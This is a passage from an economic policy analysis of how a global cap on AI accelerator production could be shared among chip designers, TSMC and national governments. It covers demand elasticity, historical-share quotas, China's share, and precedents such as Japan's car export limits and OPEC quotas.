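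The elasticity for the whole market should be lower than 1.11. A developer can avoid one company's price increase by switching to another that offers the same model, but a chip shortage would raise every company's costs. Demirer and colleagues make this point, and add that demand could respond more strongly over several years, as businesses decide whether to use AI at all.

Demand for chips could also be less sensitive to price than demand for tokens, because chips are only part of the cost of running a model. If chips made up half the cost, a 10 percent rise in their price would raise the cost of tokens by 5 percent. But if chips became more expensive, AI companies could write more efficient software and need fewer of them.

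Some recent data suggest a higher elasticity. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight 2026), an analysis for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that token prices fell 40 percent from the end of June to mid-August. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49 percent at the 1 percent of companies that spent the most and 9 percent at the typical company. When prices fall, spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

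But spending on AI was already growing quickly, so lower prices may not have caused the increase. The pattern also reversed within a month. Fortune (2026), citing the same source, the payments company Ramp, reported that the top 1 percent cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Part of the fall in average prices came from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from the same models becoming cheaper.

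Theory does not settle the matter either. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes in its model that the elasticity is above 1, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile, but does not measure it.

Rental prices give a rough idea of what buyers would pay in a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That 38 percent increase is close to the 43 percent in the example with an elasticity of 1, but it does not establish the elasticity because demand was also growing.

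The elasticity seems most likely to be somewhat below 1 in the first year of a cap and to rise later as buyers adapt. In that case, Nvidia would gain most at the start. A division that satisfied all four designers in the first year might fail a few years later.

The example also assumes that buyers can get all the chips they want at the current price, which is not true today. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. Suppose buyers wanted 120 units at a price of 40 but could get only 100. With an elasticity of 1, a cap of 70 would raise the price to 68.6, and Nvidia's break-even share would fall to 48 percent.

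### Software ties buyers to Nvidia

The example uses one price for all computing power, as if buyers could replace an Nvidia chip with any other. But many developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to a TPU or an AMD chip takes time and skilled engineers. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same rated computing power can differ in usefulness because of their memory and the stability of their software. The consultancy BCG lists differences between hardware generations as one of the obstacles to a single market for AI computing.

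Epoch AI estimates that AMD's MI355X sells for $25,000 to $30,000, well below Nvidia's competing chips. This discount alone would not change AMD's break-even share, which depends on its profit margin and the percentage by which its price rises. But if a shortage of Nvidia chips pushed more buyers to AMD, the discount would shrink and AMD would need a smaller share of the cap to break even. For example, if AMD's price rose about 64 percent and its margin before the increase was 55 percent, it would need 3.3 percent of the cap instead of 4.

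The effect of software lock-in is less obvious for Nvidia. If its customers could not switch to rivals at all, Nvidia would presumably have already raised its price to the most profitable level. A margin of 75 percent is the most profitable when the elasticity of demand is 1.33. Any cut in Nvidia's output would then lower its profit, so it would need its full old output of 65 units, or 93 percent of the cap, to earn as much as before.

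That break-even share makes Nvidia's position look worse than it would be. With 65 percent of the cap, Nvidia would lose only 1.4 percent of its profit, because its price would rise to 52.3 and make up for nearly all the lost sales. A government negotiating with Nvidia would need to know how much profit the company would lose as well as its break-even share.

The largest buyers are less tied to Nvidia than this extreme case implies. Anthropic already uses both TPUs and Trainium chips, and OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2026) forecasts that competition will increase as demand shifts towards adapting and running finished models, which takes less computing power than training new ones. Smaller companies with fewer engineers would probably find it harder to switch, so Nvidia's price could rise more for them than for the largest buyers.

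### Expected sales matter more than past sales

Designers would compare a quota with the sales they expected, and most expect to grow quickly. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97 percent to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 (东方财富网, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026). Some of that growth will come from server processors, which a cap on accelerators would not limit.

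A merchant's break-even share rises in proportion to the output it expected. If AMD expected to make 10 of the 100 units instead of 5, it would need 8 percent of the cap instead of 4. If Nvidia expected to make 60 instead of 65, it would need 55 percent instead of 59. A startup that has never sold a chip has a break-even share of zero when measured by past sales, but with no share, its investors would still lose the business they were counting on.

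Expected sales are hard for a regulator to use because every designer would have a reason to exaggerate its forecasts. Governments could instead tie quotas to recent output by regularly updating the base period, though this would also create incentives.

Growth would also make a fixed cap tighter each year. After one more year of growth at the recent pace, a freeze at today's level would allow only 40 percent of expected output. With an elasticity of 1 and the same expected market shares, the price would be 100 instead of 40. Nvidia would need 54 percent of the cap, Google 43 percent, Amazon 17 percent and AMD 3 percent, for a total of 117 percent. Nvidia would need a smaller share than under the looser cap, but Google and Amazon would need much larger ones to make up for their losses as users.

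## Leaving the split to TSMC and national governments

A cap could limit the number of accelerators without naming any designer. If the national quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose went to factories, TSMC would hold most of the world's total and would divide it among designers by choosing its customers.

TSMC already chooses how to divide its output among customers, because they want more AI chips than it can produce. Its current practice is the best available guide to how it would divide a quota.

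### How TSMC shares out its capacity

Designers first tell TSMC how many chips they expect to need, and TSMC also asks the cloud companies that will buy them. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Every customer plans for rapid growth, and they cannot all be right, so TSMC makes its own estimate of demand.

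TSMC then checks whether customers could use the chips. It looks at the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supplies and was also reviewing the cloud companies' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

Customers also have to commit early. TSMC needs more than five years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production, so it discusses products with its customers years before they ship. A customer can offer to pay in advance to secure capacity, but the terms are private, and outsiders cannot tell how much prepaying helps.

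TSMC divides its wafers on this basis and adjusts the division as orders change. Accelerators compete with server processors for the same advanced processes, and Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the two. Capacity that one customer gives up can go to another. Nvidia earlier took over some CoWoS capacity that AMD and Broadcom had released because demand for their chips was weak, according to a Morgan Stanley note reported by Wccftech.

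TSMC has so far made little use of price to ration its capacity. Wei told analysts that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive it. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent that quarter, and he joked that he envied a memory maker's 86 percent. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise in packaging prices that TSMC had not confirmed. The rise would be small for Nvidia. Packaging is only part of the $6,400 cost of a B200, so a 20 percent increase would add less than $1,280 per chip.

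TSMC is happy for customers to have their chips packaged elsewhere when its own packaging lines are full. Wei welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because a customer that gets its packaging from Intel can buy more wafers from TSMC. Nvidia and the cloud companies are also turning to the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

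### Who got capacity in 2026

TSMC does not publish how much packaging each customer gets, so figures for individual companies are analysts' estimates or reports from suppliers. Estimates of total capacity also vary. AsiaAI.FYI puts it at 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, rising to 260,000 by 2028. In March, the broker KGI forecast 170,000 a month by the end of 2027 in *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026). By July, suppliers were talking of at least 200,000, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

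Nobody has published a reliable figure for demand. An analyst on the July call said investors assumed demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. Wei said only that it was "very big".

Nvidia has the largest share of the packaging. It booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. The Morgan Stanley forecast reported by Yang implies about 770,000. A year earlier, the bank had expected Nvidia to need 595,000, including 85,000 from suppliers other than TSMC, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Nvidia's orders grew more than the bank expected, but its forecast share of the total fell from 60 to 53 percent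 because other companies' orders grew faster.

Amazon was one of the companies that gained capacity. Its chip unit, Annapurna Labs, sent TSMC more finished designs and received more three-nanometre capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple still had the largest shares of TSMC's advanced capacity.

KGI expected Broadcom, which orders most of Google's TPUs, to receive 100,000 more CoWoS wafers in 2027, the same increase as Nvidia. MediaTek has also designed a three-nanometre TPU for Google that was due to enter mass production in the second half of 2026, according to Longport's *Addressing Five Core Questions on Asia's AI Semiconductor Supply Chain*. KGI expected a smaller increase for MediaTek because TSMC was mostly expanding CoWoS-L, a newer version of the packaging, while MediaTek needed the older CoWoS-S. A designer's share can therefore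 depend on which production line its chip needs. Google is better protected than most designers because two companies now order chips on its behalf.

### Which designers do well under rationing

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company did not "play favorites" among its customers. Even if that is true, small designers could be at a disadvantage. If TSMC gave every customer 70 percent of the output it expected that customer to sell, Nvidia and AMD would keep their market shares. But a startup that expected to sell 100,000 chips might persuade TSMC that it could sell only 20,000, and would then get 14,000.

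Each step of TSMC's process favours large, established customers with plenty of money. Nvidia has years of sales that support its forecasts, and its buyers have data centres that TSMC can inspect. Nvidia can also commit to orders long before it has sold the chips. A new designer has no sales record and may have no customers until it has chips to show them.

New companies do get capacity at TSMC. When an analyst asked about TSMC's growing dependence on its five largest customers, Wei answered that there were many new players in AI and that some customers were growing very fast. Amazon's gain also shows that TSMC will move capacity towards a company with new designs, although Amazon is not a typical newcomer. Neither example is much evidence of how a small startup would fare.

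Leaving the choice to TSMC would have some advantages over fixed quotas. TSMC knows more about its customers' plans than any regulator would, and it has experience spotting inflated orders. It could also move capacity when a product failed, as it did when AMD and Broadcom needed less packaging. If AMD held a fixed quota that it could neither use nor transfer, some of the permitted output would go unused.

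### How a cap would differ from today's shortage

TSMC is responding to the shortage by adding three-nanometre plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, with production due to start between 2027 and 2028, and in October it announced another in Taiwan. According to TrendForce, it expected its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027. But a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, and TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. A designer that cannot get enough wafers now can still reasonably hope for more in a few years.

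Under a cap, TSMC could give one designer more only by giving another less. Using outside packagers would not get around this, since a worldwide cap would also count the accelerators they finished. Designers would therefore fight harder over their shares, and a company that started with a small share could be stuck with it.

TSMC would also have less reason to keep its prices down. It now gives up some profit because it wants its customers to grow and keep buying. It also risks losing orders to Intel and Samsung if it charges too much. If TSMC held most of the world's quota, its customers' accelerator business could not grow and its competitors would have little quota to offer. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers already see TSMC using its bargaining power more openly.

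In the worked example, a cap of 70 units raises the price of a unit from 40 to 57.1, and Nvidia gains 195 if it keeps its 65 percent share. If TSMC raised its own price by the full 17.1, Nvidia would earn the same 30 a unit as before the cap but sell fewer units, so it would lose 585. Google's loss would grow from 258 to 522, and TSMC would collect scarcity rent of 1,200.

TSMC would probably not get all of this rent. Nvidia is its most important AI customer, and no other designer could quickly replace so many orders, so Nvidia could bargain for a lower price. Still, the company that holds the quota is in the best position to collect the rent, so Nvidia would have much less reason to support a cap if the quota went to TSMC than if Nvidia held it itself.

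TSMC's interest in a cap is mixed. Accelerators use only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers, so TSMC could sell makers of phones and server processors some of the wafers freed by a cap. It has fewer other uses for its CoWoS packaging lines, and it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 because it expects growth. A high enough scarcity rent could make up for idle lines, but a cap would still spoil TSMC's plans for growth.

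Governments might not let one company make these decisions. The United States would probably object if a Taiwanese company could decide how many chips Google and Amazon received. Taiwan could attach conditions to TSMC's quota, such as supplying customers in proportion to their past orders or limiting its prices. But then governments would be dividing the cap among designers, with TSMC carrying out their rule.

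### Quotas for countries

Giving quotas to countries would require a rule for deciding where a chip is made. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including in packaging plants, but for now some wafers made there may have to go to Taiwan for packaging. An accelerator made this way could count against either country's quota. If inspectors counted accelerators at the packaging line, it would count against Taiwan's, even though an American company had designed it and a factory in Arizona had made its processor.

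The rule would affect which government had power over the designers. A large quota for the United States would let Washington divide the Arizona output among Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies, while a small one would require it to negotiate with Taiwan. Each government would want factories at home before the quotas were set. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let governments change the quotas in response to risks, demand, stockpiles and international tensions. Designers would then find it risky to commit to orders years ahead, because they could lose supply in a dispute between countries.

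### China's share comes first

Huawei and Cambricon do not fit a scheme that leaves the split to TSMC, because their chips come mainly from SMIC. China is also not among the countries that Al Ramiah and colleagues name as examples of quota holders.

A cap that excluded China would leave Chinese factories free to expand. Huawei accounted for only about 3 percent of the computing power shipped by the five leading designers at the end of 2025. If governments froze everyone else's output while Chinese output grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent pace of the whole industry, the Chinese share would reach about 16 percent after two years and 32 percent after three. Chinese factories may not be able to grow that fast, because export controls keep them from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines. But the other governments would find it hard to defend a cap that held back their own companies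 while China's share rose.

A worldwide cap would therefore need China's agreement, and China would want to know its quota before agreeing. A quota based on past output would give it about 3 percent, or slightly more with Cambricon and smaller designers included. China could reply that export controls had kept its output artificially low and ask for a share based on its population, which would be about 17 percent. Its share of past output would also be larger if counted in wafers than in computing power, because Chinese factories lack the newest machines and get less computing power from each wafer.

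China's quota leaves less for everyone else. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together need 72.7 units to break even, but the cap allows only 70. The table shows the effect of giving China part of the cap, assuming the three units made by other designers before the cap were all Chinese.

| China's share of the cap | Units left | Needed by the four, one world market | Needed by the four, separate markets |
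|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67.9 | 72.7 (107% of what is left) | 72.7 (107%) |
| 10% | 63 | 72.7 (115%) | 68.5 (109%) |
| 20% | 56 | 72.7 (130%) | 62.4 (111%) |

If all chips sell in one world market, Chinese chips compete with all others and the price stays at 57.1 however the cap is divided. In separate markets, Chinese chips stay in China, so a larger Chinese quota makes chips scarcer elsewhere. If China received 20 percent of the cap, the price outside China would rise to 69.3. Buyers there would pay more, which would make up for most of Nvidia's lost sales. Export controls and the limited use of Chinese chips abroad make separate markets the more realistic case today.

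China could also receive a larger quota than it could use. Ten percent of the cap in the example is seven units, more than twice what Chinese designers made before. If SMIC could not make that many, world output would stay below the cap unless China could transfer the unused part to another country. A generous quota might therefore reduce the other designers' output by more than it increased Huawei's and Cambricon's.

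Access to foreign chips might persuade China to accept a smaller production quota. If its AI companies could buy freely from Nvidia, they would need fewer chips from SMIC. But Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose export controls that would limit how many chips particular buyers could purchase. If China expected such limits to apply to its companies, it would have a strong reason to insist on a large quota.

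Once China had its quota, its government would face the same choice as Taiwan's. It could let SMIC divide the quota between Huawei and Cambricon, or set their shares itself.

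## Shares based on past output

The simplest way to divide a cap is to give every designer the share of world output that it had before. This is historical-share allocation, also called grandfathering:

quota = cap × the designer's output in the base period ÷ total output in that period

Each designer's share of the cap would equal its share of total output during a past base period. Suppose governments capped output at 30 million H100-equivalents a year, about a sixth below the rate the industry had probably reached by the third quarter of 2026. A designer with 20 percent of the output in the base period would get a quota of 6 million. Each additional percentage point would add 300,000 H100-equivalents, for which Nvidia's customers now pay about $4.4 billion.

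### Choosing the base period

The table applies the rule to four base periods, using Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and its revised count for Amazon. The figures for the last quarter of 2025, the latest with estimates for all five designers, come from Voronoi. The numbers in brackets are the percentage points each designer would gain or lose compared with using that quarter as the base period.

| Designer | 2022–2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
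|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66.8% (+1.3) | 65.2% (−0.3) | 65.0% (−0.5) | 65.5% |
| Google | 18.5% (−3.1) | 14.3% (−7.3) | 20.7% (−0.9) | 21.6% |
| AMD | 6.1% (+1.1) | 10.7% (+5.7) | 5.1% (+0.1) | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 5.2% (+0.3) | 6.2% (+1.3) | 5.4% (+0.5) | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 3.5% (+0.6) | 3.5% (+0.6) | 3.8% (+0.9) | 2.9% |

Nvidia would get about the same quota from any of these periods. Google and AMD would disagree about which to use, because a 2024 base would double AMD's share and cut Google's by a third. Under a cap of 30 million, the 7.3 percentage points Google would lose would be worth about $32 billion a year at Nvidia's current prices.

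Going back to 2022 has a limited effect on the shares because output has grown so fast that about two-thirds of the computing power shipped from 2022 through 2025 was shipped in 2025. The estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, which slightly lowers their shares in the first column. Amazon's 2024 share could be between 5 and 8 percent, because nobody outside the company knows how many of its older chips it made.

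A single quarter is a risky base for setting shares. AMD's output fell by half between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, after the United States blocked sales of its chip for China and demand for its MI325X proved weak. Its share that quarter was 3.6 percent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records a doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole market grew at its usual pace that quarter, the doubling would have raised Google's share from about 14 percent to 22 percent. Nvidia had a similar problem in mid-2026 because it was between chip generations and, as of July, had not yet recognised any sales of its new Rubin chips. A full year would smooth out most of these swings.

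Errors in the data could affect Nvidia's share more than the choice of period. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while Jensen Huang's figure was 3 million. If Huang was right and the missing chips were as powerful as the others, Nvidia's share for 2025 would be about 68 percent instead of 65.

### What Nvidia gains when shares stop moving

Nvidia's share of computing power has been steady, but forecasters expect its share of the number of chips to fall. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that Google will ship 134 percent more chips in 2027 than in 2026, while Nvidia will ship only 18 percent more. The forecast's growth rates imply the 2026 figures below. The last two columns show what would happen if governments froze the total number of chips at the 2026 level and gave each company its 2026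 share.

| | Share in 2026 | Share in 2027, no cap | Chips in 2027, no cap | Quota for 2027 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 49% | 35% | 9.1 million | 7.7 million | 15% |
| Google | 22% | 31% | 8.0 million | 3.4 million | 57% |
| All others | 30% | 34% | 8.8 million | 4.7 million | 47% |

Google would lose more than half of the chips it was expected to make and Nvidia less than a sixth, even though every company nominally gives up growth equally. An analyst quoted by Shilov thinks Google might outproduce Nvidia in 2028, but with shares based on past output it never could, however good its chips were.

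This protection could be worth more to Nvidia than the scarcity rent. Suppose that in the worked example Nvidia expected rivals to cut its sales from 65 of the 100 units to 50, but governments then capped output at 70 and gave Nvidia 65 percent of the quota. With an elasticity of 1, its profit would be 645 higher than it had expected. Higher prices on a 50 percent share would account for 150 of that, and the other 495 would be profit on quota that its rivals would otherwise have won. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, at which Nvidia lost money in the original example, it would gain about 350.

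These gains depend on Nvidia expecting to lose market share. Google's chips are smaller on average, so the shift in computing power should be less than the shift in the number of chips, and a forecast of 134 percent growth could easily be wrong. But a frozen share becomes more attractive to Nvidia as it grows less confident about its future.

### The case for and against the rule

A big practical advantage of basing shares on past output is that regulators need only past records, so they don't have to judge whose chips are better or whose forecasts are honest. This method also preserves the relative sizes of existing businesses. A designer that has hired engineers, paid for designs and ordered wafers can keep using much of what it has built.

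Basing shares on past output would also help win over Nvidia, which has the most to lose from a badly designed cap, because Nvidia's past share is above its break-even share in the worked example. Governments that wanted a cap quickly might decide that winning Nvidia's support justified giving it a share above break-even.

The argument that the rule respects contracts is weaker, because many contracts are for additional capacity. Anthropic has agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. A data centre draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it, so 3.5 gigawatts would run about 1.8 million TPU v7s, or about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 times the computing power of all the TPUs Google shipped in 2025. If shares were based on 2025 output and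 the cap were 30 million H100-equivalents, Google's yearly quota would be 6.2 million. Google could still deliver Anthropic's chips over a year or two, but it would have far fewer left for itself and everyone else.

Designers about to start production would do worst. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in mid-2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI would get no quota from any base period that ended before then, even though it had paid for the design. If regulators credited past TPU output to Broadcom instead of Google, Broadcom could give OpenAI part of that quota, but Google would lose that part.

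Basing shares on past output may also be unfair, even with better records. Nvidia's 65 percent share reflects good chips and early investment, but also software that makes customers reluctant to leave. If these companies privately agreed to freeze their shares, they would be forming an illegal cartel in the United States. Governments would impose the same arrangement for a different reason, but Nvidia's customers would pay for it in much the same way.

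### Why rivals tend to settle on past shares

D. K. Osborne's *Cartel Problems* (1976) looked at how cartel members that have divided output among themselves could stop one another from producing more than their agreed shares. It proposed that if one member raises its output, the others should raise theirs by the same percentage. The first member then sells more but gains no market share, and the price falls because the others are selling more too. If the cartel had set its output to maximise the members' combined profit, no member could profit from starting such an expansion.

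A government cap wouldn't need this threat, since inspectors would enforce it. But past shares would still have the advantage of being a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to think of it. Any other division requires someone to explain why AMD deserves 9 percent and not 8. Osborne's result shows only that a cartel can hold its shares steady once it has chosen them, not that past shares are the most profitable ones.

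Low-cost companies may still object. Richard Schmalensee's *Competitive Advantage and Collusive Optima* (1987) examined cartels whose members had different costs, including some in which every member cut output by the same proportion. It found that a leading company with a large cost advantage had relatively little to gain from colluding.

In a simple example, two companies make the same product, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they make. Each unit costs the leader 10 and its rival 40. If each chooses its most profitable output given what the other does, the leader makes 40 units and the rival makes 10. The price is then 50, so the leader earns a profit of 1,600 and the rival earns 100.

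| Cut by both companies | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 10% | 55 | 1,620 | 135 |
| 20% | 60 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 40% | 70 | 1,440 | 180 |

The leader gains at most 1 percent, and it loses money if the cut is deeper than 20 percent. Its rival would like a cut of 40 percent. The two differ because the leader was making 40 on every unit it gives up, while its rival was making only 10.

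Nvidia's high profit margin puts it in a position similar to the leader's. In the worked example, dividing the cap by past output raises Nvidia's profit by 10 percent and AMD's by 25 percent. So Nvidia might accept its past share under a mild cap and ask for more under a severe one. Google would object because its chips cost about as little to make as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so it could take customers from Nvidia if output were free to grow.

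### Japan's car quotas

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States is the closest precedent, because a government divided a fixed total among competing manufacturers. The quotas were based on each company's exports in 1979 and 1980, according to Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*. The sales and factory dates in the table come from *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017). The table's quotas are estimates based on those sales, not the ministry's own figures.

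| Maker | Estimated quota, first year | US sales, 1980 | US sales, 1984 | First cars built in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 505,000 | 582,000 | 558,000 | 1984, with General Motors |
| Nissan | 460,000 | 517,000 | 485,000 | 1985 |
| Honda | 340,000 | 375,000 | 508,000 | 1982 |
| Smaller makers | 375,000 | – | – | 1987 to 1989 |

The estimate assumes that the three large makers had about 78 percent of the exports. Their 1980 sales were 81 percent of the exports Japan counted that year, but 74 percent of the 1.99 million cars imported from Japan according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (1980, later updated).

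Toyota worried that its dealers would lose income and morale. It promoted more profitable models such as the Celica and pushed its pickup trucks, which the limit on passenger cars didn't cover. It appointed managers to sell trucks to companies and state governments, and set up a club for the dealers who sold the most.

Honda avoided the limit more successfully by building cars in the United States. It had set up an American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978, before the limit existed, and began making cars there in 1982. Its American sales rose by 133,000 between 1980 and 1984. In 1984, Japanese companies built about 139,000 vehicles in the United States, probably most of them Hondas. Honda overtook Nissan that year, even though the quota formula had given it a much smaller share. Nissan's American factory opened in 1983 but made only light trucks until 1985.

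The smaller makers took longer to escape their quotas because each had fewer cars over which to spread the cost of an American factory. Mazda began production in the United States in 1987, Mitsubishi in 1988 with Chrysler, and Subaru and Isuzu at the end of 1989.

The base period was very important to Honda. When the American car workers' union first asked for a limit in 1974, Honda sold 42,000 cars in the United States, less than a fifth as many as Toyota. By 1979 and 1980 it was selling two-thirds as many as Toyota. If Japan had agreed to a limit in 1974 and divided exports by past sales, Honda might have had a small quota during its best years of growth.

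Cars that Honda built in America didn't count toward Japan's limit on car exports to the United States, but a worldwide cap on accelerators would count chips made anywhere. The cap could also last longer than planned, as Japan's limit did. Japan announced that its limit would end by March 1984 whatever happened. President Reagan stopped asking for it in 1985, but Japan kept it until 1994 to avoid further trade disputes, even though exports had been below the limit since 1987.

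### How OPEC members inflated their claims

OPEC gave its members individual oil quotas in 1982 and argued about them for the rest of the decade. Past output was one possible basis, but members with large reserves wanted reserves to count, and poorer members with large populations wanted population to count.

Several OPEC members then raised their stated reserves without announcing discoveries nearly as large. Kuwait raised its figure by about 40 percent in the mid-1980s. Later in the decade, Abu Dhabi roughly tripled its reserves, Iran and Venezuela roughly doubled theirs, and Saudi Arabia added about half. Some of the increases were probably justified, because foreign oil companies had made cautious estimates before governments took over the fields. But outsiders could not check the new numbers, and their timing suggests that the governments had quotas in mind.

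OPEC never adopted a fixed formula based on reserves, so the higher reserve figures were bargaining claims and didn't automatically earn anyone a larger quota. Iraq got further with the simpler demand that its quota be no smaller than Iran's, and in 1988 OPEC gave the two countries equal quotas.

For chips, the equivalent of stated reserves would be planned capacity: orders, reservations at TSMC or chips that a designer says are nearly ready. TSMC already discounts its customers' demand forecasts, and customers would have even more reason to exaggerate if those forecasts earned them quota. The number of finished chips is much harder to exaggerate because packaging lines keep records of them.

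### When designers can influence the base

Past output is hard to manipulate only if the base period ends before designers learn about it. If governments announced in 2027 that output in 2028 would set the quotas, every designer would try to make as many chips as possible in 2028.

The formula gives the size of this incentive. With the cap and everyone else's output held fixed, one more unit in the base period earns a designer roughly

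extra quota per year = (cap ÷ total base output) × (1 − the designer's share)

In the worked example, the cap is 70 percent of base output. Making an extra unit would earn AMD 0.67 units of quota every year, and Nvidia 0.25. Small designers have the stronger incentive because their extra output does less to dilute the quota they get from their own earlier output. AMD's extra quota would bring in a profit of 26 a year, while the unit costs 18 to make, so AMD would more than recover the cost within a year even if it threw the chip away. Nvidia would too, but only narrowly, with a profit of 11.5 a year on a cost of 10.

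If every company raised its output to earn a larger share, the shares might hardly change, but the world would have many more accelerators just before a policy meant to limit them took effect. TSMC's production lines are full, which would slow the increase. Designers would bid against one another for wafers and memory, and the richest would probably outbid the rest.

The United States avoided this problem when it capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990. Congress based most of the free permits on fuel burned between 1985 and 1987, which nobody could change by then. A cap on chips could do the same by basing shares on output in a year that ended before governments began serious negotiations.

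With a fixed base, though, quotas five years into the cap would still reflect which chips sold well before it. A rolling base, such as the previous three years' output, would do little to fix this. Under a binding cap every designer makes exactly its quota, so its share of recent output is the share it already had. A designer with a better chip can't increase its output, so it can't earn a larger quota.

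Shares would change only if a company fell short of its quota. If AMD had another bad year like 2025 and used only half of its quota, its share would shrink and every other designer's would grow. AMD would know this in advance and make chips that it could barely sell, because each year's output would determine its share for the next. Averaging output over three years would weaken this incentive, but a designer that struggled for several years could still lose most of its quota for good.

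Letting each designer choose its best year protects companies that had bad luck. The European Union used a similar rule from 2013, when it let factories base their free emission permits on either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was better for them. Many had cut production during the recession. In a fast-growing industry, however, nearly every company's latest output is its highest. All five chip designers made more computing power in 2025 than in 2024, so letting each choose its best year would give the same result as using 2025 for all of them.

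Choosing the year with the highest share would change more. The best shares from 2024 and 2025 add up to 106.6 percent, so regulators would have to scale them down:

| Designer | 2025 base | Best share of 2024 or 2025, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.0% | 61.2% |
| Google | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| AMD | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Amazon | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Huawei | 3.8% | 3.6% |

AMD would nearly double its quota, with most of the increase taken from Nvidia, which would still be above its break-even share of 59 percent. Google would lose a little quota even though it had grown more than any other designer. A best-share rule rewards companies for having once been larger, which is odd in a market that changes this quickly.

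A fixed base period that ended before the negotiations began seems the safest of these choices. Governments could keep the shares from becoming outdated by shrinking every historical quota a little each year and distributing the difference another way.

### Mergers and exits

Some designers would merge or stop making chips, and the rule would have to specify who got their quota. If a company's quota passed to its buyer, the largest designers would have a new reason to buy the smallest. In the worked example, one percent of the cap would earn AMD about 27 a year in profit and Nvidia 33, because Nvidia's units cost less to make. Nvidia could therefore pay AMD's owners more for the quota than AMD could earn from it. Regulators would have to review these purchases even when the acquired company had almost no sales.

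If a designer closed and regulators divided its quota among the others in proportion to their size, Nvidia would benefit most. If AMD closed, for example, Nvidia would receive 3.4 of AMD's 5 percentage points. It would profit from a rival's failure even if none of the rival's customers wanted Nvidia chips. A designer in trouble would also keep a small production line running just to keep its quota.

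If companies kept their quotas after they stopped making chips, the permitted output would go unused unless they could sell it. A better rule would probably be to take back the quota of any designer that closes and reserve it for others, and to let a buyer keep only as much as it needs to continue making the acquired chips. If Google moved its TPU orders from Broadcom to MediaTek, it should keep its quota, because those chips would have counted as Google's in the base period.

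## Larger shares for Google, Amazon and other companies that use their own chips

In the worked example, Google and Amazon would lose money if governments divided a cap by past output. Microsoft and Meta would lose too, because they buy many chips and design few. These four companies own almost two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and governments might have to offer them more to get their support. Governments could base quotas on the computing power a company owns, give extra quota for chips that a designer uses itself, or set a ceiling on any one designer's share. All three rules would take quota from Nvidia.

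### Why a higher price doesn't help Google

Nvidia gains from a higher chip price because its customers pay that price. When Google makes chips for its own data centres, it is both the seller and the buyer, so a higher market price brings in no money and the cap leaves it with fewer chips to use.

In the worked example, dividing the cap according to past output cuts Google's chip production from 22 units to 15.4 and its chip use from 25 to 17.5. Google loses 7.5 units that were worth 357 to it, but saves 99 by making fewer chips. Its spending on other designers' chips stays at 120, so its overall loss is 258.

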